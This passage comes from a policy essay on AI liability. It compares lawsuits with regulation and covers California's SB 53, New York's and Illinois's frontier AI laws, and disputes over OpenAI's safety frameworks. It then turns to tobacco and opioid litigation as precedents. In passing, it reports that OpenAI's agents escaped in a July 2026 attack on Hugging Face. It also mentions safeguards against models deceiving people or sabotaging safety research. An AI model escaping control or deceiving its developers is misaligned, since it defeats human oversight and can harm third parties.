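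A shield makes liability more predictable and gives a developer a reason to adopt the standard, but its value depends on what the standard requires. In the earlier example, a $40 million precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm each year. If the standard leaves that precaution out, a fully shielded developer owes nothing when the harm occurs, so paying for the precaution saves it nothing. The developer also has little reason to look for other precautions missing from the standard, and prompting that search was the main benefit Weil hoped to get from strict liability. A shield that depends only on publishing documents is weaker still, because a developer can describe a dangerous model accurately and then release it.

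A good safe harbor also needs something like a regulator, because somebody has to write the standard, update it as models change and check compliance. Private bodies could do this, but developers might choose the most lenient one unless a public agency supervised them all.

### Whether there is a regulator to defer to

Morriss and colleagues write that litigation brings no public benefit that rulemaking or legislation could not. Their argument depends on those alternatives being available. Before it sued anyone, the EPA had a statute, testing laboratories and the power to keep an engine off the market. No federal agency has comparable powers over frontier AI, and US Attorney General Todd Blanche opposes new AI laws, according to Charles (2026), in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*. Blanche prefers cautious enforcement of existing law. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department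 creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that in November the department created a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, separate from the one that challenges state laws. That approach still relies on courts, with federal lawyers choosing the cases.

Some critics accept that there may never be a regulator. The Cato Institute's *Litigative vs. Legislative Democracy* quotes a defender of regulatory lawsuits who said that "perhaps regulating through lawsuits is better than not regulating at all". The paper replies that the public has a right to choose no regulation. It adds that lawsuits over silicone breast implants created a national scare that later science showed to be unfounded. This is the critics' best response, because a legislature that hasn't acted may have chosen not to, and a court can get the science wrong.

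However, the American record on AI is hard to read as a decision against regulation. The Senate voted almost unanimously to let states keep regulating, and *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states are increasingly doing so, with narrower bills than before. Legislatures also passed the consumer protection statutes under which the states are suing OpenAI. A judge who penalizes a company for lying about its safety tests is applying a policy that elected representatives chose. The democratic objection is much stronger against a settlement that dictates how a model must work.

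Preemption might also give courts a larger role. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would suspend state rules aimed at model development, including some safety statutes, for three years. It would keep laws "of general applicability", which would normally include negligence and consumer protection law, so developers would still face lawsuits in fifty states. The draft's federal duties might make up for the suspended statutes. If Congress preempted state AI laws without adding such duties, it would remove the rules written in advance and leave the slow, inconsistent litigation that the critics dislike.

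Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) think this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. AI Frontiers concedes that, without clear federal rules, court rulings are likely to be the default way of dealing with harm from AI.

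## The view that lawsuits should support a regulator

American law already uses lawsuits to help enforce statutes on pollution, job discrimination and fraud against the government. The statute sets the duty in advance, so judges don't have to invent a standard of care, and the lawsuits mean officials don't have to find every breach themselves. This compromise between leaving safety to the courts and keeping them out of it also fits Shavell's finding that liability and regulation often work best together.

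California, New York and Illinois have turned developers' safety commitments into legal duties, but they let almost nobody except a public officer enforce them.

### How a published promise becomes binding

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including security against theft of the model, but the developer decides what to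 promise on each.

The framework therefore has a legal force that a company's blog post usually lacks. The attorney general has to show only that the developer didn't do something it promised in the framework. He doesn't need a contract, a deceived customer or an injury.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this design as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies choose their own risk controls, and the state checks their claims about those controls. But a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

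*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, called that a mistake. The law's definitions excluded the attack because they require a developer to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm has to reach the catastrophic threshold, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

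New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, which could show the attorney general breaches that outsiders can't see. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that there were too few qualified auditors for laws of this kind.

The table compares these laws with a law and a bill that let injured people sue. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It requires their operators, among other things, to have a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

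| Law | Who may enforce it | What they can recover | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general; some employees, over retaliation | Up to $1 million per violation; for employees, court orders and legal fees | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general; a state office, over registration | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not registering | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
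| SB 315 (Illinois) | Attorney general; a state agency, over registration | Same amounts as New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| SB 243 (California) | Anyone whom a violation injures | Injunction; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; legal fees | In force |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | US attorney general, state attorneys general, injured people | Mainly damages for proven harm | Proposed |

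The penalty clauses in all three frontier laws apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model in California must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

New York and Illinois say expressly that their laws create no private right of action, which is a right for private people to sue over a violation. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's both preserve remedies under other laws, as SB 53 does. Someone injured by a model can therefore still sue for negligence and use the developer's breach of its framework as evidence, but someone who merely notices the breach can only complain to the attorney general.

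California may have left private plaintiffs another way to sue. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the attorney general but does not expressly rule out private claims. The state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers "unlawful" business practices, and in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) the California Supreme Court let private plaintiffs base a UCL claim on a federal banking law that they couldn't enforce directly. A plaintiff might try the same with SB 53, but would need to have lost money or property because of the breach, and few people could show that a missing risk assessment caused them such a loss.

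### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards to keep a model at that level from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

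OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed it.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law at least three times that year. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released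 a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach.

This defense is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI published a cybersecurity rating for Astra and gave it the highest level, so the missing cyber tier may be little more than a paperwork failure. But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI skipped the assessment that mattered most after its agents escaped in July.

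In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under the UCL and nuisance law. He may have chosen these laws over SB 53 because they allow injunctions, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for penalties. No court has yet decided what OpenAI's frameworks required, and only Bonta can seek penalties under SB 53.

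### Whether to let private plaintiffs in

David Freeman Engstrom's *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013) sets out the dispute over private enforcement. Supporters say that private plaintiffs add information, expertise and money, and can act when an industry has captured its regulator. Critics say these plaintiffs are overzealous, uncoordinated and unaccountable. The legal review site Jotwell describes a related worry, that private suits take away an official's freedom to ignore a breach that is real but not worth pursuing, as the missing cyber tier might be.

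Engstrom's interest is in arrangements between these positions, in which an agency screens private suits or takes them over. Existing American laws give agencies very different amounts of control:

- **Job discrimination.** A worker must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission can say whether it thinks the claim is sound, but it can't refuse the letter that lets the worker sue.
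- **Pollution.** Under most federal environmental statutes, the Environmental Protection Agency can block a citizen's suit only by bringing a case of its own.
- **Fraud against the government.** Under the False Claims Act, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money. The Justice Department can take over the case, settle it or have it dismissed.
- **Medical malpractice.** More than thirty states have at some time used panels to screen claims. Their opinions are usually only advisory, but in some states a plaintiff who goes to trial after an unfavorable one has to post a bond.

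The pollution model would suit SB 53 best because the law's main weakness so far is that an accusation can go unanswered. Citizens usually have to give 60 days' notice before they sue a polluter. If SB 53 had a similar clause, the Midas Project could have given notice in February, and by mid-April Bonta would have had to bring the case himself or let the group do so. A judge could then have decided whether the wording was ambiguous, which would have been useful even if OpenAI had won.

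Engstrom is cautious about giving agencies such powers. An agency may not be able to tell a good case from a bad one, or may favor the cases that bring political rewards. If lawmakers allow private suits because they fear that an industry will capture the agency, it makes little sense to let the agency veto them. The pollution model limits this danger because an agency that wants to protect a company has to sue it. (It could still bring a weak case on purpose, so courts can let the citizen continue if the official case isn't diligent.)

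A better argument for keeping private plaintiffs out of these particular laws is that AI developers write their own frameworks, unlike factories, which have pollution limits set for them. The more people who can sue over a promise, the more reason a developer's lawyers have to make it vague or leave it out. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, already describes SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Private enforcement would therefore work better if a regulator first set minimum standards. The RAISE Act lets a state office require further reporting and publication, but that power doesn't extend to how safe a model must be.

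### Fixed penalties and proven damages

The state can impose a fixed penalty even when nobody has been hurt. If a developer skips a risk assessment and the model turns out to be harmless, no one has damages to claim, even though the developer took the same gamble as it would have with a dangerous model. The state also doesn't have to prove what the breach caused. But damages rise with the harm, so they give a company more reason to worry about large accidents than a capped penalty does.

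The caps on penalties in the frontier laws are low. For the smallest company that has to pay them, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Suppose a developer promises the $40 million precaution from the earlier example in its framework, then quietly drops it. A court would have to find 40 separate violations a year at California's maximum, or 14 at New York's, before the penalties matched the saving. Those numbers assume the state always finds out, and would be about ten times as high if it had only a one in ten chance. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, treat this balance between the certainty and the severity of penalties as a basic choice in designing AI laws.

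Legislators have considered larger sums. New York's original penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, if the violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53, including its liability provisions, after the industry lobbied.

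SB 243 combines the two approaches. An injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a case may be worth bringing even when the harm is hard to value. The user can also recover legal fees, which matter more than the minimum because few lawyers would take a $1,000 case without them. A user still has to show a real injury, so a watchdog group could not sue just because an operator's suicide protocol was poor.

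### Whether compliance should be a defense

Lawmakers have to decide whether a victim can sue a developer that followed a safety statute but still injured someone. A safe harbor like the one in SB 813 would block such a suit, which American product liability law generally allows. Under that law, following a safety rule helps the maker's case but doesn't decide it. Breaking the rule makes the product defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses.

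The frontier laws don't make compliance a defense to other claims. They could hardly do so while developers write the frameworks, because companies would then be setting the terms of their own immunity. A 2025 Rhode Island bill went much further toward holding developers liable. According to AI Frontiers, it would have let injured people who weren't users recover even from a careful developer if the AI system's conduct would have counted as negligent or intentional had a human done the same thing.

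### Protection and rewards for employees

Much of the evidence of a broken safety commitment is inside the company, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting it. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a strong rule for employees, who can seldom prove an employer's motive directly.

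However, it protects few of them, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who happens to find a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of legal violations, not reports of dangers that break no law.

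Illinois has a similar ban on retaliation but omits California's rule on proof. SB 315 also sets no penalty for retaliation, so an employee who loses a job would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

None of the three laws offers a reward. Under the False Claims Act, the person who brings a successful case usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which may not tempt someone whose career and company shares are at stake. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, which can be much larger. But an employee seeking that reward would have to show that the company broke securities law, for example by misleading investors about its safety testing.

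### The European approach

The European Union relies more on victims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault had caused harm, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Member states still have to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. That directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, the court must presume that it was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A victim can therefore base a claim on a breach of a public rule, as the middle view recommends. But only individuals can claim, so a company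 such as Hugging Face could not use the directive after an attack. A developer that skips a safety test without hurting anyone owes nothing under the directive, and the EU leaves that breach to the regulators who enforce its AI Act.

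## Did tobacco and opioid litigation work?

Supporters of lawsuits against AI developers often cite the tobacco and opioid cases as proof that courts can discipline a powerful industry, while critics cite them as proof that courts act late and that the money isn't spent as intended. People who want lawsuits to support a regulator can point out that no federal agency had clear power over cigarettes at the time, and that the agencies with power over opioids used it too little.

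The tobacco suits raised the price of cigarettes and made the industry's internal files public, but only after forty years of failed cases. The opioid suits have produced about $58 billion in settlements, but there is much less evidence that they have saved lives.

### Forty years of lost cases

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, four years after the first large studies linked smoking to lung cancer. By 1994 they had filed about 800 claims without collecting any damages. In the early cases, the companies argued that they could not have foreseen the danger. Once warnings appeared on packs in 1966, they argued that smokers had known the risk and accepted it.

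The companies also made each case as expensive as they could. *Decades of Deceit*, by Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, who represented Minnesota against the industry, calls this the "General Patton" strategy. The name comes from a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, who wrote that the company had won by making its opponents spend all their money. A cigarette company could justify spending millions to defeat one smoker, who had only one claim to win, because a single loss would have invited thousands more suits.

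Rose Cipollone sued three tobacco companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first such award against the industry. An appeals court overturned the award, and the case went to the US Supreme Court. The family dropped the case in 1992 because continuing would have cost far more than they could expect to win.

The companies' chance of having to pay, as used in the earlier arithmetic, was close to zero for four decades. Negligence law applied to them throughout, but it gave them almost no financial reason to change how they made or sold cigarettes.

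### Why the states had more leverage

In May 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Most other states brought similar suits over the next few years. The industry's best defense had been that smokers chose to smoke, and these suits avoided it because the plaintiffs were states.

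It also made the harm easier to prove. A smoker had to show that cigarettes caused her own cancer, but a state could use statistics to estimate how much smoking had added to its total medical bills. Smoking cost the country more than $50 billion in medical care in 1993, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). The states could afford a long fight because private lawyers paid the costs of the litigation in return for a share of any winnings.

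In 1997 the companies and the states agreed on a national settlement that needed an act of Congress. It would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco and protected the companies from class actions. Senator John McCain proposed a tougher bill that would have raised the price of a pack by $1.10. Congress rejected both in 1998. By then Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies. The agreement didn't involve the FDA, and Congress didn't give the agency authority over tobacco until 2009.

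### What the 1998 settlement changed

The tobacco companies agreed to pay the states every year, without end. The payments were to exceed $200 billion over the first 25 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*. They increase with inflation, by at least 3% a year, and fall when the big companies sell fewer cigarettes, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains.

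Smokers paid for the tobacco settlements through higher prices. On the day the states signed the national agreement, the largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, which was about what the settlements cost them. The American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* gives a total of $246 billion over 25 years, which corresponds to the national agreement plus the four separate ones. That is almost $10 billion a year, or about 43 cents for each of the roughly 23 billion packs Americans were buying annually.

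The settlement probably improved health mainly by raising the price of cigarettes. A pack cost a little over $2 in 1998, so an extra 45 cents was an increase of about 20%. Economists usually find that a 10% increase in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, so a 20% increase would reduce it by about 8%. *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (2002), by David Cutler and colleagues, valued the health benefits in Massachusetts through 2025 at $65 billion, about ten times as much as any other effect, including the payments to the state. The paper projected these benefits from expected changes in smoking and did not measure lives saved.

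A tax could have had the same effect, but Congress had just refused to pass what amounted to one. Supporters can say that lawsuits saved lives when Congress would not act. The refusal also strengthens the critics' complaint that the settlement was a tax in disguise.

The agreement also banned billboards, cartoon advertising and marketing aimed at young people, and it dissolved three trade groups. It paid for a foundation that ran an antismoking campaign called "truth". Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared areas where teenagers had seen the campaign more often with areas where they had seen it less. Smoking among students in the study fell from 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers attributed only about 22% of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. This is still some of the best evidence that part of a settlement changed behavior.

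The long-run figures are harder to interpret. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and 24% in 1998. The figure is now nearly 10%, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. The smoking rate fell by about half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement. The proportional decline sped up from just under 2% a year to about 3%, but higher taxes, indoor smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed after 1998.

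### Protecting the companies that signed

A cigarette maker outside the settlement could have undercut the companies that made payments and ignored the advertising limits. Attorney General Heidi Heitkamp told the North Dakota Legislature (1999) that how to get every company to join was "the big fight in the negotiation".

The solution was for each state to pass a law requiring companies outside the settlement to put a similar amount per cigarette into escrow as security for future claims. A state without such a law risked losing part of its own payments. Small companies that joined early owed no payments on roughly their existing sales, but a new company had no existing sales to exempt. The states had sued to punish the big four companies, but these laws protected them from competition.

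The protection was incomplete at first because an outsider could get back any part of its deposit in a state that exceeded that state's share of what the company would have owed nationally as a member. If a new company sold cigarettes only in a state due 2% of the national payments, and put into escrow the same $40 million it would have owed as a member, it could recover all but $800,000. New companies used this refund to sell cheaply in a few states at a time, until the states amended their laws.

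Frank Sloan and colleagues concluded in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the Tobacco Industry* (2004) that the agreement did the companies no major harm and that some of its features seem to have made them more profitable. The settlement could still have worked, since a price increase reduces smoking even if the seller stays profitable. But it did little to punish the companies.

The payments also gave the states an interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might then miss its settlement payment, and the judge reduced the bond after dozens of states asked him to.

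### Where the tobacco money went

The agreement's preamble promised "significant funding for the advancement of public health", according to the text on R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024). But its terms let the states spend the money on anything, and most used it for other purposes.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports that states expect to collect $21.7 billion from settlement payments and tobacco taxes in fiscal year 2026. They are spending $728.6 million of it, or 3.4%, on preventing smoking and helping people quit. This is less than a quarter of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends, and only Maine meets the recommendation. Tobacco companies spend more than $8.6 billion a year on marketing, almost twelve times what the states spend on these programs. The campaign lobbies for more prevention funding, but these gaps are too large for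 its bias to change the conclusion.

In December 1998 arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who had represented Mississippi, Florida and Texas. The tobacco companies paid these fees on top of the settlements, so the fees did not directly reduce the states' share. But a company that expects to pay a fixed total probably doesn't care much how it is divided, so the states might have got more if their lawyers had got less.

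### How Minnesota opened the files

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994. The injury suits of the 1980s had already produced about 1.7 million pages of company documents, and another 4,000 pages had recently leaked from a law firm that worked for one of the companies. Minnesota's lawyers kept demanding documents for almost four years, even though many lawyers thought the leaked pages were so damaging that nobody needed more.

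The plaintiffs eventually received more than 33 million pages from the tobacco companies. The judge ordered the companies to put 26 million in a warehouse in Minneapolis and 7 million in another in Guildford, England, according to *Filtered or Unfiltered Information* (1999). The companies tried to withhold many documents as confidential legal advice, but the judge ruled that much of this material was not protected, because the evidence indicated that the companies had used their lawyers to help commit a fraud.

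The public might never have seen any of this. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick had first ruled that documents would stay secret unless one of the parties introduced them as evidence. He opened the files in March 1998, according to the Associated Press' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998). The companies themselves had asked him to. Congress was considering measures to force full disclosure, and the companies hoped to forestall them by putting the documents online, according to the Non-Smokers’ Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail*. Humphrey had also said that he would accept no settlement that kept the documents secret, Minnesota Daily's *Plaintiffs* reported during the trial.

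Minnesota's settlement and the national agreement both required the tobacco companies to publish documents. Carrier (2021) reported in *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco* that the Minneapolis warehouse held 28,455 boxes and 93 million pages when it closed in 2021. The library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) maintains an online tobacco archive of more than 14 million items. By late 2024, 1,209 publications had cited the university's collections of industry documents, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

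Researchers used the files to show that company scientists had privately accepted that smoking caused cancer and nicotine was addictive, while their employers publicly denied both. In 2000 a World Health Organization inquiry used them to describe how the companies had tried to undermine the organization's work on tobacco. No regulator had obtained anything comparable in the previous forty years. Obtaining these files is the clearest success in the record, and it supports Wagner's argument that litigation is most useful when companies conceal what they know.

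The documents also made later cases possible. The Justice Department sued the industry in 1999 under the federal racketeering law, and in August 2006, after a trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. A settlement would have left that allegation untested. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled that the statute allowed only orders to prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, and they delayed the first ones until November 2017, 18 years after the government sued. They also had to keep publishing documents from smoking and health litigation until 2021.

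Individual smokers, whose claims weren't affected by the states' settlements, finally began to win too. In *Engle*, a class action that began in Florida in 1994, a jury found that smoking caused a list of diseases and that the companies had concealed the danger. The Florida Supreme Court broke up the class in 2006 but let its members rely on those findings in their own suits. Thousands did, so they didn't have to prove from scratch what the Cipollones had spent nine years litigating.

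### The opioid settlements

Purdue Pharma introduced the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it aggressively. More than 900,000 Americans have since died of opioid overdoses, at first mainly from prescription drugs, then from heroin and most recently from fentanyl.

States, counties, cities and tribes filed thousands of lawsuits against drugmakers, distributors and pharmacies, mostly from 2017. Federal courts sent their cases to a single judge in Ohio, Dan Polster, for the stages before trial. He pushed the parties to negotiate, and most of the large defendants eventually settled. All opioid settlements since 2019 are worth an estimated $57.8 billion, according to WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma’s settlement by the numbers* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025) lists the largest:

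| Defendant | Maximum payment | Main change in conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | $21 billion over 18 years | Share shipment data and flag suspicious orders |
| Johnson & Johnson (manufacturer) | $5 billion over 9 years | Stop making and selling opioids |
| Walgreens (pharmacies) | About $4.95 billion over 15 years | Check prescriptions for warning signs |
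| CVS (pharmacies) | $4.9 billion over 10 years | Check prescriptions for warning signs |
| Teva (manufacturer) | $4.25 billion over 13 years | Stop promoting opioids in certain ways |

Some of these changes are the kind of rule a regulator might write. For example, the distributors send their data to an independent clearinghouse, so that a pharmacy can't hide a large order by splitting it among suppliers. The distributors must also limit how much of a controlled drug each pharmacy can order, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports that these limits have made some pharmacies reluctant to stock buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat opioid addiction. Doctors who treat addiction might have pointed out this problem if an agency had proposed the limits for public comment.

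The states had learned from tobacco and limited how the opioid settlement money could be spent. At least 85% of the money that goes directly to states and local governments has to address the opioid epidemic, according to National Opioid Settlements (2024). Partnership to End Addiction says 70% has to pay for future work rather than past costs. Lawyers' fees and expenses were also lower, at about $2 billion of the $26 billion from Johnson & Johnson and the distributors.

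The limits on spending opioid settlement money have worked only in part. State and local governments spent about $3.7 billion in 2025, much of it on addiction treatment and recovery housing (Pattani (2026), *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere*). The roughly 17,500 uses that Pattani and her partners catalogued also included $150,000 for street lighting in New Jersey and $36,200 for a pickleball court in West Virginia. Louisiana gave 20% of its money to sheriffs, some of whom spent it on police equipment (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic (2026), *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash*). The problem is harder to detect when a government spends settlement money on an existing treatment program and then cuts the program's ordinary budget by the same amount. Washington, D.C., had a dispute over this in its 2027 budget (Spears and Pattani (2026), *Budget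 Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*).

Even so, addiction programs have received a far larger share of the opioid money than smoking prevention ever got of the tobacco money. A spending rule in the settlement evidently helps, even when enforcement is weak.

### Purdue's bankruptcy

In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive OxyContin was, and the company and three executives paid more than $600 million. Purdue kept selling the drug, and from 2008 to 2018 its owners, the Sackler family, took $10.7 billion out of the company, though nearly half went to taxes. The penalty was small relative to the profits, like the capped penalties in the new AI safety laws.

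When the lawsuits grew too large, Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. Its first plan would have protected the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, from further suits in return for a contribution of up to $6 billion. The US Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four in June 2024, ruling that bankruptcy law does not let a court protect such people from lawsuits unless those who might sue them consent.

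The ruling seems to have improved the deal. Under the final plan, worth at least $7.4 billion, the Sacklers pay at least $6.5 billion over 15 years, and anyone who refuses the money can still sue them. The plan took effect on May 1, 2026. A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over the business, and the California Attorney General reports that it is barred from marketing opioids and will have an independent monitor. Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run the archive that will help house them. It already held more than 6 million documents, according to Tasker.

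Individual opioid victims will get little. Victims or their survivors who can show that prescribed Purdue opioids caused the harm can expect at most about $16,000. The other major opioid settlements pay individuals nothing.

### Public nuisance claims in court

Public nuisance was the main claim in about 3,000 of the government suits. It let governments ask for money to end the opioid epidemic without proving how each person became addicted. Several courts have since rejected this use of the claim.

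| Court | Judgment or sum at stake | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oklahoma Supreme Court, November 2021 | $465 million against Johnson & Johnson | Nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling products |
| Ohio Supreme Court, December 2024 | $650 million against three pharmacy chains | A state statute abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products |
| Federal appeals court for West Virginia, October 2025 | $2.5 billion sought from three distributors | State law allows the claim, so the trial court must reconsider |
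| Maryland Supreme Court, March and April 2026 | $152 million against two distributors | Distributing drugs is not a public nuisance |

Oklahoma's opioid case was the first to reach a trial verdict. After 33 days of evidence, the trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay for one year of a plan that covered 21 government programs. The state's supreme court reversed the ruling five to one. The majority held that the nuisance statute had historically dealt with local disturbances connected with land, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021). It also thought the judge had gone "too far" in creating and funding government programs, as NonDoc's *Johnson & Johnson opioid decision, McCurtain County election* reported. This resembles the critics' complaint that such suits turn judges into legislators.

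Ohio's decision depended on a statute. In 2002 the state's supreme court let the city of Cincinnati bring a nuisance claim against gun manufacturers. The legislature responded by amending its product liability law so that a product liability claim "also includes" any public nuisance claim about the sale of a product, and by abolishing all product liability claims except those the statute allows. Two counties that had won at trial argued that the change affected only claims for compensation, and that they were seeking money to abate the epidemic. A majority of the Supreme Court of Ohio rejected this argument in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024) because the word "also" added a new category of claim, whatever the plaintiff was asking for. A legislature can therefore take this claim away, but in Ohio a federal trial judge let it proceed for years after the legislature had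 done so.

The companies had agreed to most of the settlements before these rulings. Peter Weinberger, a lawyer for the local governments, credited nuisance claims with nearly $60 billion in settlements, according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal of $650 million opioid*. If courts in more states had ruled the same way early, the total might have been much smaller. But the pharmacy chains agreed to their national settlements a year after the Oklahoma decision, so they evidently still saw a serious risk of losing elsewhere.

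Nuisance law differs so much between states that the Maryland and Ohio rulings don't decide the outcome in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta is using a nuisance claim against OpenAI. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes knowing it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million in 2019.

### Whether the suits reduced overdoses

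More than half of the fall in opioid prescribing between 2012 and 2020 came before the main wave of lawsuits. Pharmacies dispensed about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2012, 59 in 2017 and 43 in 2020, according to the CDC. Opioid deaths rose by 67% between 2017 and 2023, mostly because of illegal fentanyl, which none of the defendants sold.

Annual overdose deaths fell slightly in 2023, the year after the first large payments, and continued to fall in 2024. The settlements may have contributed by paying for treatment and for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. But governments had spent little of the money by then, and the supply of fentanyl and the number of people at risk were also changing, so the effect of the settlements can't be determined from the timing alone.

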